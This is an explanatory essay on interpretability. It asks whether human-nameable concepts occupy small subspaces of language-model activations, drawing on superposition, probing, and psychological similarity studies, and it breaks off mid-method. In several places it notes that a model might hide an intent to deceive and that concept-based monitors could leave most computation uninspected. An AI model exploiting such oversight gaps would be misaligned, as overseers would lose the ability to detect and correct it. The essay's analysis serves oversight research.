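# Do human-relevant concepts occupy small subspaces of model representations, and does it matter for oversight?

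## What does it mean for a concept to take up part of a model's internal space?

For every token of a text (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of neural networks, have found traces of many familiar concepts in activations, such as whether a statement is true, whether a film review is favourable, and whether a word is masculine or feminine. A concept that researchers can detect almost perfectly might account for most of an activation or for only a thousandth of it.

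The share of a model's internal space that human concepts occupy matters to anyone supervising the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that a model's outputs may hide an intention to deceive. Overseers therefore also examine the model's internals, and many of their tools start from a concept that somebody can name. If such concepts make up only a small part of what a model computes, an overseer could check every one of them, find nothing wrong, and still leave most of the computation uninspected. Whether that is a real danger depends on what is small, and "human concepts occupy a small part of the model" can refer to at least four different quantities.

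Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts. Their examples include "a dog" and "the colour red", but their definition doesn't require a concept to have a name, and a network may well use concepts that people have no word for. Human-relevant concepts are the ones that people have, or could learn, and have some reason to track. In practice, a concept qualifies if people can sort examples by it. If they can divide statements into honest and dishonest ones, for instance, they can look for honesty in the model's activations. The set of human-relevant concepts varies between people and can grow, since a radiologist has concepts that most patients lack and could teach them some. Concepts outside this set can also affect people, because an internal signal that nobody can name may steer a model towards something harmful.

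### Activations, directions and subspaces

Suppose each activation in a toy model consists of two numbers, and one activation is (3, 4). We can draw it as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. By Pythagoras, the arrow's squared length is 3² + 4² = 25. An activation with 1,000 numbers is an arrow in a 1,000-dimensional space, and its squared length is still the sum of the squares of its numbers.

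In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the activation that researchers study most is the residual stream. It consists of one vector per token, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any layer, this vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier attention modules, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at a single token. Because the network builds the stream by addition, it is natural to ask which parts add up to a given activation.

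A direction is one line through this space. We find how far an activation extends along it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in an arrow of length 1 on that line, then adding the products. The activation (3, 4) extends 3 units along the horizontal direction (1, 0), which accounts for 9 of its 25 units of squared length, or 36%. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation for the Matterhorn, which would extend far along directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak" at once.

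A set of directions spans a subspace, which contains every point reachable by adding multiples of those directions. This subspace is called their span. Two arrows that do not lie on one line span a plane. The dimension, or rank, of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it, so three arrows that lie in the same plane, but not all on one line, span two dimensions. Any activation splits into a part inside a given subspace and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the activation. The subspace's share of the variance is the fraction of the total squared length that falls inside it, summed over many activations after subtracting their average.

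### How researchers find a concept

The simplest way to get a concept vector is to take two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and subtract the model's average activation on the second set from its average activation on the first. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to single words. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recall the 2013 observation that "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

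A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold, that a researcher trains to detect a labelled concept. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but to show that the network uses it, the researcher has to change the activation and watch how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the concept vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and ablation removes the activation's component along v. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on six levels, with "some decoder can detect it" at the bottom, interventions that change behaviour near the top, and successful prediction of untried cases above those.

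Both methods for finding a direction can pick up more than the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may also capture other differences between them. For example, if the dangerous requests in a sample are all longer than the harmless ones, the "danger" direction will partly represent length.

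Even when one method gives a clean estimate of a concept's subspace, another method may give a different one. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) ran short biographies labeled for gender and profession through the text model BERT and estimated a subspace for each concept by several methods. They then measured how well a newly trained probe could detect the concept inside the subspace (retention) and outside it (leakage). A subspace built from an ordinary classifier retained all the detectable gender information, but a probe could still find much of it outside. LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, also retained everything and left almost nothing outside. BERT apparently encodes gender information more than once, and the subspace found for it depends on the estimation method.

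Two further tools need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which activations vary most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first *k* lines span the *k*-dimensional subspace that captures the most variance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. People then name each direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

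PCA directions depend heavily on the data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on five different bodies of text and found that 26–59% of the features matched between any two of them. For PCA, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. So a PCA measurement of how much of a model's internal space a concept takes up depends partly on the text sampled.

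### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these tools rest on the assumption that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that distance along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Written out, an activation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where each *a* is the direction of one concept and each *z* is the strength of that concept in the text at hand. Peng and colleagues illustrate it with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final. The strengths for tennis, for each player, for England and for a decisive victory would all be positive, while nearly every other *z* in a very long list would be zero. Such a sum is sparse.

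The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, has known counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A circle needs a plane, so this concept has rank at least two. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such claims are definite only once one specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of the concept. The definition can make a large difference. In one of their cases, researchers probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello and got 62–75% accuracy when they labelled the pieces black or white, but 99% when they labelled the same pieces "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

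The direction that carries a concept may also differ from the direction that best detects it, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) explains. For a probe to read one concept cleanly, its direction has to be nearly at right angles to the directions that carry the other concepts, and it can therefore be far from the direction that carries the concept it reads. Two researchers could report different directions for the same concept and both be right, if one is steering the model and the other is probing it.

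### More concepts than dimensions

A 1,000-dimensional space can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A model that writes about tennis, tax law and protein chemistry presumably needs more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap.

Shi and colleagues consider the smallest possible case, in which a single number represents two concepts. The number is +1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A reader who takes positive values to mean the first concept and negative values to mean the second is wrong only when both are present, because the two values cancel and the text appears to contain neither. If each concept appears independently in one text in a hundred, both appear together in one text in ten thousand.

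Larger spaces can hold far more concept directions with little overlap. If 100,000 directions share 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair must overlap by at least 0.03, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Randomly scattered directions typically overlap by about that much. If ten concepts are present at strength 1, the small overlaps mostly cancel, and the reading for an absent eleventh concept is around 0.1 instead of 0, which is easy to tell from 1. With a thousand concepts present at once, the error would be about as large as the signal, so the scheme depends on sparsity. Garg and colleagues proved that if a text never expresses more than *k* concepts at a time, the number of dimensions needed to read them all with linear probes grows roughly as *k*² times the logarithm of the number of concepts stored. For a fixed *k*, the number of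 concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition has been demonstrated in small trained networks. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, because its main symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can have other causes. Some overlap may also be useful in itself. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a small set of concept directions with human ratings and found evidence that models align the directions of related concepts, so that the angle between two directions reflects how related the concepts are.

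### Four things that can be small

With this vocabulary, the claim that human-relevant concepts occupy a small part of a model splits into four.

1. Few directions per concept: each concept needs only one direction, or a handful. An overseer can then detect or remove it cheaply.
2. A small joint span: all human-relevant concepts together lie in a subspace of few dimensions. The remaining dimensions are then a definite region that no human concept reaches.
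3. A small share of the variance: most of what changes from one activation to the next lies outside the named concepts. A description of an activation in human terms then leaves most of it out.
4. A small share of the causal work: the model's behaviour mostly depends on something else. Only in this case does a monitor that looks for named concepts miss most of what drives the model.

No item on this list implies the next. For example, in a 1,000-dimensional space, twenty concepts with one direction each span at most 20 dimensions, or 2% of the space, but a hundred thousand such concepts can span all of it. Evidence that every concept is small is therefore not enough to determine how much of the space they span together.

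A small span can also hold most of the variance. The twenty directions are 2% of the dimensions. If activations have a variance of 45 along each of them and a total variance of 100 across the other 980, the twenty directions carry 900 of the 1,000 units of variance, or 90%.

Concepts that make up a small share of an activation's variance can still have a large share of its causal effect. Suppose an activation is the sum of ten named concept vectors, each of length 1, and an unnamed remainder of squared length 90, all at right angles to one another. The activation's squared length is 100, so the named concepts make up 10% of it. If later layers gave the remainder zero weight, the named concepts would account for all of the activation's effect on the output. Experiments are needed to find out how far real models are from this extreme, because the size of the remainder doesn't determine it.

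If all human-relevant concepts together fit into twenty dimensions, each one takes up at most twenty.

### What chance alone would give

The percentage of variance a subspace captures means little unless we know how much a random subspace of the same dimension would capture. In a space of *d* dimensions, an activation's squared length is the sum of its squared components along any *d* perpendicular directions. If those directions are chosen at random, none is favored, so each contributes 1/*d* of the squared length on average. A random *k*-dimensional subspace therefore captures *k*/*d* of it on average.

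In 1,000 dimensions, twenty random directions capture 2% of a given activation, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. If twenty concept directions capture 10%, that is five times chance, but 500 directions that capture half do no better than random ones. Removing a 20-dimensional concept subspace also removes, on average, 2% of any unrelated direction. No subspace of *k* dimensions can capture more variance than the first *k* principal components, which in real models usually capture far more than the *k*/*d* expected by chance in *d* dimensions.

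The baseline holds only for a subspace chosen before looking at the activation. Methods that search a large dictionary for the few best-fitting items need a higher baseline. Among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the ten that best match an arbitrary activation will capture about 14% of it, while ten directions fixed in advance would capture 1%.

### What "the rest" can mean

If human-relevant concepts had a small joint span, the rest of the model's space could be defined as the subspace at right angles to that span. Researchers could then project an activation onto that subspace and study what is there. Superposition can make this impossible. For example, if 100,000 overlapping concept directions span all 1,000 dimensions of a model's space, no direction is at right angles to all of them, and ablating their span would delete the entire activation.

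An activation can still have leftover content. The activation with ten named concepts has a remainder of squared length 90, regardless of the other 99,990 directions. This remainder lies inside the span of the named directions, so it could also be written exactly as a combination of human concepts, but that would generally take around a thousand of them, too many for the description to be useful. Calling part of an activation "unnamed" means that no *short* list of named concepts adds up to it, and how much counts as unnamed depends on how long a list is allowed. For this reason, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, defines its J-space as a set of sparse combinations of word-related directions rather than as a subspace.

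The leftover content also distorts the readings of absent concepts. In the same example, each of the ten present concepts has a reading of exactly 1. If the directions of the other concepts are scattered at random, the activation as a whole will give about eighty of them readings above 1 by chance. Ranking all 100,000 concepts by their readings would therefore place the ten present concepts below about eighty absent ones.

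## How many dimensions do human judgements of meaning and similarity need?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have been estimating how many dimensions are needed to reproduce people's judgements of meaning, and their estimates range from two or three to several hundred. If fifty were enough to reproduce every such judgement, fifty directions in a model might hold everything an overseer could ask about. The estimates are evidence about the joint span of human concepts, but they come from people's behaviour and don't show whether a model contains matching directions.

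### Turning ratings into a map

A psychological space is a map on which the distance between two items reflects how dissimilar people judge them to be. Roger Shepard developed the best-known way of building one, multidimensional scaling, in the early 1960s. Researchers collect a similarity rating for every pair of items, then use an iterative procedure to move points around until the distances between them fit the ratings (Marjieh, Sucholutsky et al., 2022, *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*). To choose the number of dimensions, they can repeat this in one dimension, then two, then three, and stop when adding another barely improves the fit.

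If people find three items equally different from one another, a map of those differences needs two dimensions, because the items form an equilateral triangle. A fourth item, equally different from the other three, needs a third dimension. A distance map of *N* items never needs more than *N* − 1 dimensions, so a map of 36 foods needs at most 35, however much people know about food.

The number of dimensions also depends on how people turn a felt difference into a rating. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, warn that stretching or compressing all distances by the same rule can change the dimensionality of the map. Suppose three tones of rising pitch lie on a line, at distances of 1, 1 and 2. If people report the square root of each distance, the ratings are 1, 1 and about 1.4. These are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the map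 needs two dimensions. With a hundred tones, it would need 99. Both maps rank the pairs in the same order, so a scaling method that uses only this order, as Shepard's did, can still place the tones on a line.

The smallest well-known estimate, three dimensions, comes from a different kind of rating. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the semantic differential, a set of seven-point scales between opposite adjectives such as good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. In an early analysis, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 of these scales. Many of the scales were correlated, since people who call a thing good also tend to call it pleasant. Factor analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, gave three main factors: evaluation, potency and activity. The same three appeared in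 many languages, and researchers have since found a version of them inside language models. But the three factors explained only about half of the variance in the ratings, and they capture a word's connotations much better than what it refers to, so a cathedral and a grandfather might both be rated good, strong and slow.

### The odd one out

The THINGS database contains photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Rating the similarity of every pair once would take 1.7 million judgements. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) instead showed online workers three photographs without captions and asked which object was least like the other two. This avoids numerical scales, which some people might use more generously than others, and the third object gives people a context for comparing the other two. A tomato goes with milk if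 the third picture shows a table, but perhaps not if it shows wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The team collected 1.45 million judgements, about one for every 730 possible triplets.

Their model, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, none of them negative. The similarity of objects *i* and *j* is the dot product of their lists:

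sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

The probability that people keep *i* and *j* together and reject *k* is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)).

For example, the model might have one dimension for animals, one for wooden things and one for small things. A beetle might have the values (1.5, 0, 0.5), a bison (2, 0, 0) and an abacus (0, 1, 0.5). The similarity is then 3 for the beetle and the bison, 0.25 for the beetle and the abacus, and 0 for the bison and the abacus. The model predicts that about 90% of people will reject the abacus.

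Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty proportional to the sum of all the values. The penalty encourages sparsity, as in a sparse autoencoder. Since no value is negative, a dimension can never reduce the similarity between two objects, and people can usually name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it, such as foods, tools or things made of metal.

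Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. Fitting the model shrank many of them almost to zero, leaving 49. The median object had non-zero values on 14 of these. The number of dimensions was more stable than the dimensions themselves. Eleven reruns from different random starting points gave between 47 and 50 dimensions, but on average about 39 matched closely between any two runs.

To measure how predictable people's judgements are, the team showed each of 1,000 new triplets to about 25 people. Always guessing the majority answer would be right 67.3% of the time, which no model can beat, while guessing at random would be right 33.3% of the time. The model with 49 dimensions was right 63.7% of the time, about 89% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

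### Why the counts differ

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, extended the dataset to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people, and the same method now gave 66 dimensions, more than before. They had predicted almost exactly this number from subsets of the earlier data, using a curve that levels off at about 67.5. Some new dimensions came from splitting an old one, such as a mixture of plants and green things. Others were narrower, such as desserts instead of food in general.

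Accuracy did not improve, however. It was 64.6% on the smaller dataset and 64.1% on the larger one. A narrow dimension rarely matters for a random triplet. Suppose 20 of the 1,854 objects are musical instruments. About one triplet in 3,000 will include at least two of them, which gives around 480 such triplets among 1.45 million and around 1,560 among 4.7 million. The extra data can make the dimension detectable, but predicting every one of those choices correctly instead of guessing at random would raise overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Fine distinctions matter more when all the objects come from one category. The larger dataset did improve predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles, on seven of eight existing sets of ratings. The plateau near 67.5 therefore applies to random triplets of these objects. A study that used only triplets of birds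 might well find dimensions that this one could not.

The sparsity penalty reduces the number of dimensions. If each object has the same value on two dimensions, we can merge them into one by multiplying the values by √2. The similarities stay the same, but the penalty on those values falls by 29%. The fit therefore tends to merge dimensions that are nearly identical.

Researchers also have to decide when a dimension has shrunk enough to discard. Zheng and colleagues used a threshold on its average value. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) considered that arbitrary and replaced it with a statistical test in *VICE*. Their method estimates the uncertainty of each value and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero. It also replaces the penalty with the assumption that values come either from a narrow cluster around zero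 or from a much wider spread. On the original THINGS judgements, VICE kept 44 dimensions on average over 20 runs and SPoSE kept 52, with almost equal accuracy. The gap was proportionally much wider for a set of 36 foods, where VICE needed 5 dimensions and SPoSE 16. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), which gave the odd-one-out task to vision models, used a VICE solution with 45 dimensions.

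Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found even fewer dimensions, 35, in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. They converted the 4.7 million judgements into a table of pairwise similarities, hid parts of the table, and chose the number of dimensions that best predicted the hidden parts. The 35 dimensions predicted new choices almost as well as the published 66 (63.97% against 64.12%), and they matched separate ratings of 48 objects with a correlation of 0.90, about as high as the original SPoSE model's. The same judgements can yield 35 dimensions or 66, depending on the method and its rule for keeping a dimension.

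Disagreement between people also affects the number of dimensions. Hebart and colleagues found that the ceiling rises from about 68% to 86% when the same person answers a triplet twice. At least some of the apparent noise is therefore probably stable differences between individuals, although memory may have helped because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets after the original. A model of pooled answers cannot represent these differences. The developers of VICE give the examples of a chef, who may sort foods differently from other people, and a linguist, who may have a more complex representation of an adjective. Noise can also increase the number of dimensions. Mahner and colleagues warn that surplus dimensions fitted to chance patterns may still look meaningful to someone who inspects them.

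The number of dimensions depends on the items, even with the same method and stopping rule. Mahner and colleagues' method selected 2 dimensions for 92 images of faces, bodies and objects, 10 for 120 images of animals, and 268 for the free associations that people gave to 8,647 English words. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, 1.8 million odd-one-out judgements of 600 photographs of materials yielded 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". Materials are a much narrower domain than the objects in THINGS, yet they produced more than half as many dimensions. Unless the 66 dimensions for THINGS already include all 36, the two sets together span more than either does alone. The 49-dimension study covered only concrete concepts, as Riesenhuber (2020) noted in *How the mind sees the world*, and abstract ones such as debts and promises are hard to photograph.

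What similarity judgements reveal also depends on the question people are asked. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged triplets from the same 190 objects by how the objects look, what they are for, or where people would find them. The researchers built a separate model from each group's answers, because someone sorting by colour and shape need not use what they know about which objects belong in a kitchen.

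Some well-known counts are not estimates of how many dimensions these judgements need. Binder and colleagues (2016) chose 65 attributes in advance because there was evidence that the brain represents them. The attributes cover sensory, motor, spatial, temporal, emotional, social and cognitive experience, and people rated hundreds of words on each. McRae and colleagues (2005), as Zheng and colleagues recount, asked people to list properties of 541 objects and collected 2,526, some as specific as "is used to hammer nails".

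| Number | Study | Items | What people did | What determined the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Osgood and colleagues | 20 concepts | Rated them on 50 adjective scales | Factor analysis |
| 65 | Binder and colleagues | Hundreds of words | Rated each attribute | Researchers' choice |
| 2,526 | McRae and colleagues | 541 objects | Listed properties | Count of distinct answers |
| 49 | Zheng and colleagues | 1,854 objects | 1.45 million odd-one-out choices | Sparsity penalty and threshold |
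| 66 | Hebart and colleagues | 1,854 objects | 4.70 million odd-one-out choices | Same method, more data |
| 44 (average) | Muttenthaler and colleagues | 1,854 objects | About 1.5 million odd-one-out choices | Statistical test |
| 35 | Mahner and colleagues | 1,854 objects | 4.70 million odd-one-out choices | Prediction of hidden similarities |
| 268 | Mahner and colleagues | 8,647 words | Free associations | Prediction of hidden similarities |

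### The nearest-neighbour argument

In 1986 the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson raised an objection to two-dimensional maps of similarity that more data cannot remove. Suppose a map includes the word "fruit" along with apple, plum, fig and a dozen other fruits. People rate most of these fruits as closer to "fruit" than to each other, so "fruit" would have to be the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, which is impossible on a plane.

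To see why, suppose that apple and fig both have "fruit" as their nearest neighbour. Apple and fig are then further from each other than either is from "fruit", so the line between them is the longest side of the triangle that the three points form. The angle at "fruit" is opposite that side, so it is the largest of the three angles and must be more than 60°. The same is true of any two points whose nearest neighbour is "fruit", so a full circle around "fruit" has room for at most five of them, or six if we allow ties.

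Tversky and Hutchinson examined 100 sets of similarity data. Most of the perceptual sets, such as those on colours and sounds, were compatible with low-dimensional maps, but many of the conceptual sets were not. Sets that included a category name were the least compatible. A low-dimensional map of such data may fit most of the ratings tolerably but misplace the item that most of the others are closest to.

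The limit rises with the number of dimensions. A point can be the nearest neighbour of two others on a line, five on a plane and twelve in three dimensions, and in eight dimensions the maximum is in the hundreds. The argument therefore rules out the two- and three-dimensional maps that psychologists often drew, but not a map with 49 dimensions. Tversky and Hutchinson also used a stricter test, which treats the items as a random sample from a continuous distribution. It allows far fewer shared neighbours than the geometric maximum, and many of the conceptual datasets failed it.

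SPoSE avoids the limit in another way, by measuring similarity with a dot product instead of a distance. In one dimension, the item with the largest value is then the most similar partner of every other item, however many there are. A category name with large values could be highly similar to all its members in very few dimensions. The number of dimensions the judgements need therefore depends partly on the rule that converts positions into similarities. Zheng and colleagues also tried ordinary distances, which predicted people's choices slightly worse. The THINGS studies do not test how well SPoSE handles category names, because a photograph always shows a particular fruit rather than fruit in general.

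For taxonomies, a tree, which has no dimensions, may work better than any spatial model. In an additive tree, the distance between two items is the length of the path along the branches that connect them. If twenty fruits are each joined to "fruit" by a branch of the same length, "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of every one of them, and the tree represents this exactly.

### Is similarity a distance at all?

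Tversky had already questioned the use of distance in 1977. A distance has to obey three axioms:

- every item is at distance zero from itself;
- the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A;
- the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the detour through B.

Human judgements appear to break all three metric axioms. People recognise some pairs of identical items as the same more readily than others. Tversky's participants rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica resembles Cuba, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union, but hardly anyone would call Jamaica and the Soviet Union alike.

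Tversky proposed comparing sets of features instead. If item *a* has the features A and item *b* has the features B, then

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term rewards shared features, and the other two subtract those that only one item has. If α is larger than β, the features peculiar to the first item count for more. Most people know few things about North Korea that are not also true of China, but many things about China that are not true of North Korea, so the comparison that starts from North Korea gives the higher similarity.

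Defenders of maps answered that a judgement can combine a symmetric distance with other factors. Carol Krumhansl (1978) added a term for how crowded the map is around each item. Robert Nosofsky (1991) attributed many asymmetries to biases towards particular items, such as prominent ones. Shifts of attention can account for the Caribbean example, because people weigh geography heavily when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, and politics when they compare Cuba with the Soviet Union. Each comparison then satisfies the axioms on its own stretched version of the map. These repairs work, but they add adjustable quantities that the dimension count doesn't include.

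Victor and colleagues offer a way to check whether similarity is symmetric without first fitting a map. They ask people which of two items is more similar to a reference item. Suppose people usually say that *x* is closer to *y* than to *z*, that *y* is closer to *z* than to *x*, and that *z* is closer to *x* than to *y*. No symmetric distance can produce these answers, because the distance between *x* and *y* would have to be smaller than itself. The odd-one-out task has no reference item, so it cannot reveal this kind of asymmetry, and the good fit of SPoSE and VICE is not evidence that similarity is symmetric.

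### From dimensions to concepts

Like a model's activation space, a psychological space can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions. Twenty yes-or-no dimensions allow more than a million combinations, and SPoSE represents 1,854 kinds of object in 49 dimensions by giving each a different mixture of those dimensions.

The THINGS estimates support a lower bound. Mahner and colleagues' model predicted hidden similarities less well with fewer than about 35 dimensions. If similarity works like a dot product, people seem to draw on at least roughly that many distinctions when they compare photographs of everyday objects. The case for 66 as a minimum is weaker, since 35 dimensions predict new choices almost equally well. Both figures apply only to one task and one set of items. Words and materials may add dimensions, and pooled judgements of random triplets can miss distinctions that are rare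 or that only some people make. None of these studies sets an upper limit on how many distinctions people can make.

A subspace of a model could reproduce every odd-one-out choice in THINGS and still leave out concepts an overseer would want to track, such as honesty and deception. People have little reason to use those concepts when they compare pictures of objects.

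## How much of a network is needed to predict human judgements and brain activity?

Researchers can compress a network's activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and check how well the result still predicts people's judgements or brain activity. In studies of image classifiers, word vectors and language models, between three and a few dozen dimensions recovered much of what the researchers measured. Most of these results indicate how many dimensions the concepts span together, but they provide little evidence of how much of the network's variance lies in those dimensions or how far the network relies on them.

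### Six dimensions for animals

*Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks* (Jha, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) used VGG-19, an image classifier whose last layer before the output represents each picture as 4,096 numbers. The human data were similarity ratings for six sets of 120 photographs: animals, vehicles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixed set. Ten people had rated each pair of pictures within a set.

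Their method, similarity-driven dimensionality reduction (SimDR), forces the 4,096 numbers through a bottleneck. A matrix B turns each picture's activation x into a list of only *k* numbers, and the predicted similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their short lists:

sᵢⱼ = (Bxᵢ) · (Bxⱼ)

Training adjusts B until the predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, and the test uses pictures left out of training. The team repeated this for values of *k* from 1 to 64.

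With six dimensions, the model's predictions accounted for 60% of the variance in the ratings for the animals (R² = 0.6) and 49% for the mixed set. Across the sets, accuracy hardly improved beyond 10 to 20 dimensions, which is less than half a percent of the full 4,096.

Compression made the predictions less accurate. An earlier method, which kept all 4,096 features and learned one weight for each, scored 0.74 on the animals, while a bottleneck of 64 dimensions scored 0.64. On the other five sets the gap was between 0.01 and 0.06. The bottleneck may have overfitted, because it has 262,144 adjustable weights and 100 training pictures provide only 4,950 pairs to fit them to. The animal result therefore doesn't establish that animal similarity needs more than 64 dimensions.

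The directions that matter for human judgements also differed from those along which activations vary most. When Jha and colleagues replaced the bottleneck with the first 64 principal components and reweighted those, R² fell to 0.47 on the animals and 0.31 on the mixed set. It rose slightly only on the vegetables.

Each domain seems to need some dimensions of its own. For the animal pictures, a two-dimensional bottleneck separated primates from other animals, and a six-dimensional one also produced groups such as birds, rodents and grazing animals. Models trained on one set of pictures did poorly when Jha and colleagues tested them on all six sets. The performance of a single model trained on all six sets also levelled off after a few dimensions, but that model worked well only for animals, vehicles and the mixed set. Fruits, vegetables and furniture required more specialised features. So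 the figure of six dimensions applies to one domain at a time, and all the domains together must span more.

### Connotations in word vectors

Osgood derived his three factors (evaluation, potency and activity) from people's ratings of words on scales between opposite adjectives. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) looks for the same structure in the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models. An embedding matrix gives each token its vector before any layer processes it.

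For each scale they chose ten pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and great–awful. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged:

d = (1/10) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and d, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The team computed scores for 301 words on 28 scales and compared them with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

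In a PCA of the table of scores, the first three components held between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated, each component would hold 3.6% on average, and the three largest in a sample of 301 words would hold roughly 16% by chance. The first component was clearly evaluation. The second ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", which Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy, whereas the second component in the survey data was potency. The third was close to activity.

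These percentages are shares of the variance of 28 scores, not of the embeddings. With only 28 directions, this procedure could not have found a large subspace in a model whose vectors have more than a thousand dimensions. About half of the variance in the scores also lies outside the three components. Kozlowski and colleagues find the result encouraging for AI safety because traits such as safe–unsafe may share a small subspace that would be easier to audit. I put less weight on this because distinctions an auditor needs can disappear in such a subspace.

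In the survey, bad–good and sick–healthy both loaded heavily on the evaluation component, so measuring that component alone would hardly distinguish a fraud from an illness.

The number of useful dimensions also depends on which words are studied. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, found directions for valence, arousal and dominance, which closely resemble Osgood's factors, in an older set of word embeddings. Across 27 emotions, however, positions on valence and dominance correlated at 0.96, so two dimensions described the emotions almost as well as three.

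Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether the overlap between scales affects a model's answers. They moved a word's starting vector towards one end of a scale, by 35% of its length, and prompted the model to choose which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to choose "kind" for winter. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity of the two directions. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

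Whitening the space, which equalises the variance in every direction, could lessen such side effects by reducing the correlations between scales. But whitening also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Some of the overlap between scales evidently reflects connections that people make themselves, so a steering method that removes it also distorts the concepts.

### Predicting brain activity

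Brain recordings provide a test that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of rating scales. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) used three datasets. Nine people with electrodes in or on their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast, three people with implanted electrodes watched the film *Cars 2*, and eight people heard stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Paris and Finn fed transcripts to five trained language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and to a GPT-2 with random weights, and took activations from five layers of each.

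Their method, reduced-rank regression, finds the directions in a model's activations that best predict all the recording sites together:

1. Fit a linear model that predicts the response at every site from the full activation. If X holds one activation per row and W the fitted weights, the predictions are Ŷ = XW.
2. Find the *k* patterns across sites that account for most of the variation in these predictions. Call them Vₖ.
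3. Trace the patterns back to the language model. The product WVₖ gives *k* directions in activation space.
4. Discard everything in the activations outside the span of those directions, fit a new linear model on what is left, and test it on held-out recordings.
5. Repeat with larger and larger *k*, and note the smallest one that reaches 99% of peak performance, at well-predicted and poorly predicted sites alike.

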